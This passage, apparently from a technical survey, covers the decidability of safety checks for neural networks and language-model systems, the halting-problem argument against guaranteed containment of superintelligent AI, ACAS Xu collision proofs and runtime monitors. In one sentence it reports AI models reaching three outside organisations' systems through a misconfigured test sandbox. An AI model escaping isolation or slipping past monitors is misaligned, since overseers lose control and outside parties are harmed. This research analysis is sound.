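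Dantsin and Wolpert say that their result does not rule out algorithms that test restricted classes of networks. Networks with a fixed number of fixed-width registers are one such class.

### Fixed weights and a longer window

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes each new token from a window of recent tokens, using attention layers to copy information between positions in the window. Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that, for any Turing machine, a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each with a fixed number of bits, can simulate the machine on inputs of any length if the window is long enough.

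The window serves as a queue. Each token contains one tape symbol and a control state. At every step, the transformer reads the symbol in the oldest token and the control state in the newest, then adds a token with a new symbol and control state, and the oldest token drops out of the window. The transformer finds the oldest token using a positional encoding, a number that depends on how far back a token is. This number is 2 for the oldest token, 1 for the newest and 0 for the others, and the attention layer copies from the token with the highest number. A small ReLU network then applies the machine's rules.

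A binary counter shows how much such a loop can do with a few rules. Suppose the window contains some bits, lowest first, followed by the marker #, and the control state is either "carry" or "no carry":

| Oldest symbol | Control state | New symbol | New control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | carry | 1 | no carry |
| 1 | carry | 0 | carry |
| 0 or 1 | no carry | unchanged | no carry |
| # | no carry | # | carry |
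| # | carry | stop | |

If a window of four tokens starts as 000# with a carry, it contains 100# after four steps, 010# after eight and 110# after twelve. After it reaches 111#, the next round sets all the bits to 0, and the loop stops after 32 tokens in total. With a window of 101 tokens, the same rules produce about 10^32 tokens before the loop stops.

Li and Wang prove that such a transformer with a window of length proportional to s can solve a decision problem exactly when a Turing machine can solve it with memory proportional to s, provided s is at least the length of the input. With windows of polynomial length, these transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The simulation can be slow, because the transformer may have to go through the whole queue to simulate one step of the Turing machine.

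At any particular window length, this transformer is a loop with a fixed amount of memory, so its safety is decidable. But no algorithm can decide in general whether such a transformer reaches a bad state at some window length. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. This also requires an unbounded window, which the paper calls a limitation.

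Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to calling results of this kind proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, whereas many of the proofs use a different model for each input length. In Li and Wang's construction, only the positional encoding changes with the input length, but a longer window still means a different network.

### A fixed model with a longer string

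A fixed model can use unlimited memory if the software around it stores the extra text. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider a string that may be much longer than the model's window. The model reads the tokens at the front of the string, the software adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward by one token. They admit that this "might seem peculiar", since developers train language models to continue the text in the window rather than add to the end of a much longer string.

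The procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a list of rules, each of which gives an output for one combination of symbols at the front of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a Lag system whose rules read two symbols can simulate any Turing machine, if some of the rules can add two symbols at a time. If every rule adds only one symbol, the string never gets longer, because each step also removes one. Such a system can still simulate any linear bounded automaton, whose tape is only as long as its input.

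They then converted a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They wrote a system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and tested the model on every rule, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The model gave the correct output for all 2,027.

The proof about the Lag system and the tests of the model together imply that the model could run any program, without anyone having to run a long one. The tests were exhaustive because they covered every case the simulation presents to the model. They assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which changes in batch size or hardware can prevent.

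The model is finite, and a few thousand runs can check it completely. The undecidability comes entirely from the string outside it. If the software has room for only a million tokens, the whole system is finite too.

### Prompts of every length

Cui and colleagues argue that the software managing a language model's context largely determines what the model can compute. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace earlier text with a summary. If the model's context window is the only memory, such a system needs only a fixed amount of it, however long the prompt is. Other software can let the model run Python programs. If those programs have unlimited storage, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine, whatever the model does.

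These differences matter both for checking whether the system is safe on one particular prompt and for checking whether it is safe on all prompts, whatever their length.

| How the software handles long text | Memory | One prompt | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises earlier text | Constant | Decidable | Decidable |
| Adds one token to the string per step | Proportional to the prompt | Decidable | Undecidable |
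| Can add two tokens per step | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Runs any program, with unlimited storage | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A system that summarises is a finite automaton that reads the prompt piece by piece, so a search through its states covers prompts of every length. In the second row, the loop's memory is fixed for any one prompt but grows with the prompt's length, and there are infinitely many prompts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary linear bounded automaton accepts any input at all, so none can decide whether an arbitrary system of this kind is safe on every prompt.

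Long inputs can cause undecidability even without a loop. In 2024, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied transformer encoders, which read a whole input in one pass. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such encoder, whether some input makes it accept, if the encoder computes in the idealised arithmetic common in theoretical work. With fixed-width arithmetic, they found that the problem becomes decidable, because rounding limits what attention can do. For example, attention spread evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is more than 512 if the fraction has eight bits. The problem is still very hard, and it is NEXPTIME-hard in some of the cases they studied.

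*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) contains a similar result for graph neural networks, which take a graph of any size as input. No algorithm can decide whether a given ReLU network of this kind accepts every point of at least one graph.

### Whether undecidability limits AI verification

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will be contained. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program P, we could write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence on the grounds that such a system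 could run any program.

The argument and the constructions above are valid for programs with unlimited memory. But an actual computer has a fixed amount of memory at any given time, so a checker could in principle decide whether the computer ever enters a bad state.

This reply is correct but of little practical use because, as Minsky warned, real computers have far too many states to search. The storage limit can also change if a system can rent more, and a result for one terabyte may not hold for two.

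The exact-arithmetic answer is sometimes more useful than the finite one. The four-line program never stops in exact arithmetic, but with wraparound it stops at any bit width. At 64 bits, this would take about 1,750 years at a billion passes a second. A checker that accounts for the format must report that the loop is unsafe, but the exact answer better predicts what the program does over any shorter period. A model with unlimited memory can therefore approximate a large computer reasonably well, and its undecidability is a good reason not to expect one practical method to work for every program.

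Melo and colleagues, who base their argument on Rice's theorem, propose avoiding the problem by building AI systems from components already proved safe and requiring every system to eventually halt. Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable, since Rice's result also holds for programs that always return a value. A system can also do harm before it halts, and if someone restarts it with its memory intact, it is part of a longer loop.

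If the number of passes through the loop has a known limit, a checker can treat the loop as one deep network. The problem is then decidable even for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, though it may still take far too long to solve.

Building systems so that a proof is possible is the more promising half of the proposal, because undecidability rules out only a general method. The four-line program belongs to an undecidable class, yet three short checks prove that it never stops. The second counter is always 0. The checks show that the program goes from line 0 to line 1 with the first counter at 1 or more, from that state to line 2 with the first counter unchanged, and from line 2 back to line 0. Each check covers a single pass and uses only linear constraints, so a solver for ReLU networks could do all three. Together they cover a run of any length. With 8-bit wraparound, the first check fails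 at 255, where the real loop goes wrong.

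## Networks acting in an environment

Whether aircraft can collide depends both on the turns that a network advises and on how the aircraft move. Control engineers use the term "plant" for the system that a controller acts on, which here is the aircraft. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines a network-controlled system by seven components, including the starting states, the unsafe states and the rule by which each action changes the state. The network is only one of the seven, so even a complete table of its outputs isn't enough to determine whether the system is safe.

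### The same network in two cars

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Once a second, a network reads the distance d, a whole number of metres from 0 to 7, and sets the speed to ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3) metres per second. When d is 0 or 1, the speed is 0; when d is 2, it is 1; and when d is 3 or more, it is 2.

If the car responds immediately, its distance goes from 7 metres to 5, then 3, then 1, where it stops. Now suppose the car always moves at the speed the network output one second earlier. If it starts from rest at 7 metres, it is still moving at 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, and it crashes. Only the first car is safe, although the network's table of outputs is the same in both.

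### Finite models of the environment

The first car's state is its distance, which has 8 possible values. The second car's state also includes the last speed the network chose, which gives 8 × 3 = 24 states. The network and the model of the car form a loop with a fixed amount of memory, so a checker can decide whether the car ever hits the wall by searching these states.

If nobody knows which car the network will control, the checker can let the delay vary from one second to the next. Like other outside inputs, a varying delay adds arrows to the graph, and a proof then covers every pattern of delays.

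If the controlling software can be in M states and the environment in P, the checker may have to search M × P combinations. If a model describes each aircraft's position, heading and speed with four 8-bit numbers, adding an aircraft multiplies the number of states by 4.3 billion, even though the network stays the same.

Some tools build a finite model of a continuous plant. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) describes one, Pessoa, that replaces a physical system with an equivalent finite-state machine. When no exact equivalent is available, a tool can divide the plant's states into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if any point in the first can move to the second. If no path through the cells leads to a collision, the plant is safe. But a path to a collision may be a false alarm, because the points the plant can reach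 in a cell may not be the ones that lead to the collision.

### Continuous plants

With a continuous plant, loop reachability can be undecidable even without a network. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1999 paper in which Pascal Koiran and Cristopher Moore show that a formula in one or two variables, applied repeatedly, can simulate a universal Turing machine. If the network controlling such a plant always output 0, no algorithm could decide in general whether the plant reaches a bad state.

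A plant with simple equations can run a two-counter program by itself. It has one mode for each line of the program, each with its own linear rule, and it stores the counters in its state and switches modes when a number crosses a threshold. The network's finite precision doesn't prevent this, because the plant's state stays exact whatever the network receives. These results are about equations, though, and a real aircraft can't store an unlimited number of digits in its position.

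Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the problem is at least semi-decidable for a large class of plants. This means an algorithm will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but may run forever otherwise.

Their method writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite strings and accepts a string if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. It can read three numbers together, one digit of each at a time, and check that the third is the sum of the other two. Its state needs to track only the carry that must come from the digits to the right. Automata can also multiply by fixed fractions and test linear inequalities, and Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2022 that an automaton can check whether a ReLU network computes a given output from a given input.

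If an automaton can describe the plant too, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the automata for the network and the plant into one that relates each state to the next.
2. Chain k copies of it together, which relates each state to the state k steps later.
3. Restrict the result to runs that begin in a starting state and end in a bad state, and check whether the automaton accepts anything.
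4. If it does, stop and report that a bad state is reachable. Otherwise, increase k by 1 and repeat.

Each check ends, even when there are infinitely many starting states, because one automaton represents them all. The method covers plants with several linear modes. Schilling and Zimmermann say such plants can describe adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front.

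If the system is safe, k increases forever. After a million steps, the algorithm has shown only that no bad state is reachable within a million steps. No algorithm can confirm safety for every safe system in the class, because the class includes the trivial plant of the two-counter construction.

### Working backwards from a collision

A continuous plant doesn't rule out a definite answer for a particular system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft on when to turn, prevent collisions. They made assumptions that favour the system:

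- The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The network's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors make no errors.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The system gives a new advisory every second, and Bak and Tran check for collisions each time it does.

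Bak and Tran round the state of the two aircraft (their relative position, heading and speeds) and compute the network's inputs from the rounded values, whereas Jia and Rinard rounded the inputs themselves. The rounded state is used only to compute these inputs, and the aircraft in the model still move continuously.

The search begins with the collision states. If position is divided into 500-foot squares, speed into ranges of 100 feet per second and heading into ranges of 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets of these states. This is the product of 4 squares for position, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical cases (the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or approaching it).

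For each set, the checker computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the system had just given a certain advisory. It can do this because the equations of motion are linear while the advisory stays the same. The checker then runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier positions, keeps only the cells where a network gives that advisory, and steps back another second. If no cells remain, no encounter leads to that set of collisions. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.

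This encounter is a collision in the system with rounding. Bak and Tran then simulate the original networks from the same starting state, without rounding. They halve one of the grid sizes and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

| Own speed, feet per second | Grid | Sets of collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 500 feet, 100 feet per second, 1.5 degrees | 1,267,200 | Collisions in the original system, usually within a minute |
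| 1,000 to 1,200 | 250 feet, 50 feet per second, 1.5 degrees | 3.7 million | Rounded system safe, proved in 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 | Refined repeatedly | Varies | Collision in the original system at 964.1 |

In one collision, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a second, more worrying collision, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third, which takes 159 seconds, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passes directly behind the aircraft, so the angle that represents it jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision.

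Random testing would probably miss many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of the two vertical cases, matching the number of encounters in an earlier evaluation of the networks. A batch contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they were approaching the same altitude. In the second case, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a simulated collision, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

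### What the proof for fast aircraft covers

Like Jia and Rinard's check, the 32-minute proof covers only the system with rounding, and it covers that system only at whole seconds. Two aircraft that each fly at 1,200 feet per second towards the other get 2,400 feet closer every second, so they could enter and leave the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could handle continuous time by enlarging the sets of states, but they didn't do this. The problem doesn't affect the collisions they found, which occur at moments the search checked.

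Bak and Tran also prove that, if every backward search ends, refining the grid eventually leads either to a proof for the rounded system or to a collision in the original one. A search could in theory go back forever without reaching a starting state, although Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

Bak and Tran's approach used much less processor time than an earlier analysis that divided the plant's states into cells. The earlier analysis, of a similar but simpler system with both speeds fixed, took 227 hours of processor time to examine 74 million cells. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, roughly a hundredth as much. However, the cell method can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, while Bak and Tran's method assumes there are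 none.

### Why single-pass properties missed the collisions

Researchers had been checking the same networks against the ten *Reluplex* properties for five years. One requires the system to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. A network can satisfy this property and still advise the turn too late, as in the encounter with the slow aircraft. A property of a single pass through the network doesn't include the aircraft's speed or the advisories that follow, both of which affect whether a turn is early enough.

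The properties also cover only selected situations. An advisory that sends the aircraft back into the intruder's path violates no property if none covers that situation. Someone could add a property that forbids it, but they would first have to know which advisories lead to collisions, which the closed-loop analysis determines.

Researchers still often compare solvers on single-pass properties. Ladner and colleagues used the same ten properties in the 2026 competition, posing them as 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each.

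### Proofs for a limited number of steps

Most recent work on closed loops analyzes a fixed number of steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable when the plant is nonlinear. Tools therefore compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach an unsafe state.

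*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses each curved function in the plant's equations between linear upper and lower bounds. A solver can then treat the plant as extra network layers and stack the steps of the loop into one deep network. When the bounds are too loose, the solver can divide the range of a state partway through the run, as well as split neurons into cases.

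The new tool was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 numbers in the plant's state and 10 to 50 steps. Random simulations suggest that the required property is false in four of the problems. The tool proved the property in six of the other eight. A cruise-control problem with 50 steps took half a second, and a navigation problem with 30 steps took 14 minutes. No tool in the comparison could prove the property in the remaining two problems, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking.

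These proofs are about a simplified plant. Following the competition's guidelines, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous equations with a step-by-step version, in which the next state is the current state plus its rate of change times the step length. They note that the two versions behave differently in a closed loop. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the plant with a second neural network that approximates it. A proof about that network covers the real plant only if someone can bound the approximation error.

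### A proof for unlimited time, with rounding

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, prove safety for an unlimited time, taking the network's rounding errors into account. In their example, a robot at distance p from an obstacle chooses a speed v towards it and keeps that speed for T seconds. If p − Tv is at least 0, the robot doesn't hit the obstacle before its next choice. If the network always chooses a speed that satisfies this condition, the robot stays safe forever. The proof uses the same kind of single-pass argument as the one for the four-line counter program.

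Now suppose the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ. If the robot can only move forwards, no strategy is safe, because even at a chosen speed of 0, an error can push it forwards in every period until it reaches the obstacle, however early it stops. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose v so that p − T(v + δ) is at least 0. With T = 1 second and δ = 1 centimetre per second, a robot touching the obstacle has to back away at 1 centimetre per second or more.

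The proof for a network then has three parts. First, engineers use a logic for continuous motion to prove that every controller obeying the condition is safe. Next, a solver for exact arithmetic checks that the network obeys the condition for every error within an allowance. Finally, another tool chooses fixed-point formats for the network's numbers that keep rounding errors within that allowance. The same allowance can also cover sensor and motor errors.

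Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extended a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had developed for exact arithmetic in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They applied the extended method to cruise control and to a system that keeps aircraft apart vertically. One of the existing conditions for cruise control was unsafe under small output errors, so they had to change it before they could prove anything about the rounded network.

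A finite-precision network can therefore be proved safe for unlimited time even when its plant is continuous. The semi-decidability result rules out a method that always finds such proofs, and this method requires people to supply a model of the plant and a condition that works.

### Environments that nobody can model

A language model that talks to users, browses the internet and runs other software also acts on an environment, but nobody has a rule that gives this environment's next state. An algorithm can decide a problem only if the problem is completely described. "Will this system cause harm?" is not yet described completely enough to be a decision problem, so it is neither decidable nor undecidable.

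One way to pose a decision problem is to assume that the environment can send any input at any time. A checker can then, in principle, prove claims about the system's outputs that hold whatever users and websites do, such as "the system never sends a payment command without first receiving an approval code". But "no customer ever loses money" also depends on what the bank does with the command and who has the code, and the problem description includes neither.

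Allowing every possible environment can also make a claim false for every controller. Bak and Tran point out that a fast intruder that deliberately chases the aircraft can cause a collision whatever the system advises. To prove that the aircraft never collide, we have to assume something about how the intruder flies.

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true, and they can be false without anyone noticing. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

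### Properties that mention the world

The claim "the network labels every stop sign correctly" has a similar problem even for a single pass. Bollig remarked that nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog. For stop signs, even a perfect list of arrays would not be enough, because the same array can come from different scenes. A camera may record identical pixels from a real stop sign and from a picture of one on the back of a van. In thick fog, a road with a sign and a road without one may both produce a plain grey image. The network gives the same output for the same pixels, so it is wrong in one of the two scenes, and nobody can tell from its table of outputs which scene the camera was facing.

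We can replace the claim with one a computer can check, such as "the network gives the right label on these 10,000 photographs, and on every image within a certain distance of them". This new claim is decidable, but it depends on labels that people supplied, and the images within that distance may not include a sign half covered in snow.

Another replacement is a model of how images arise. One set of problems in the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues call "real-world distribution shifts", joins a generative model to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The generative model turns a short list of numbers into an image, so changing the list a little can change the whole style of the digit. Deciding whether the classifier correctly labels every image generated from a given region of lists is an ordinary verification problem for the combined network. Finding out whether real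 handwriting varies in the same way as the generated images requires collecting handwriting.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Every closed-loop proof depends on a model that may be wrong, but a violation can be informative even if the model is too favourable. Bak and Tran give this as their reason for making the strong assumptions that intruders fly straight and pilots follow advisories promptly. Real intruders may turn and real pilots may react slowly, but some encounters do match these assumptions, and a system that fails in them can't be safe in general.

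After a successful proof, engineers no longer have to test whether the aircraft could collide under any sequence of advisories. They still have to check the proof's assumptions, such as that the aircraft turns at 3 degrees a second and that the sensor error is below the limit. They can measure both directly. They can also compare the model with a simulator, as *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does for a car on a highway, though the simulator may also differ from a real road.

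Software can keep checking some assumptions while the system runs. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use a tool called ModelPlex, which takes a proved model and derives a formula that holds only for control decisions the model allows. Engineers first used such formulas to monitor running systems and block unsafe decisions. A monitor can also compare the plant with its model. If the model assumes that the intruder flies straight, but the intruder's measured heading changes by 3 degrees in a second, the assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies.

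The system then needs something safe to do. Some robots can safely stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and by the time the monitor detects the turn there may be no manoeuvre left that avoids a collision. Engineers need another proof, with weaker assumptions about how the intruder flies, to show that such a manoeuvre always exists. The monitor also depends on its sensors and can check only the assumptions that someone thought to write down.
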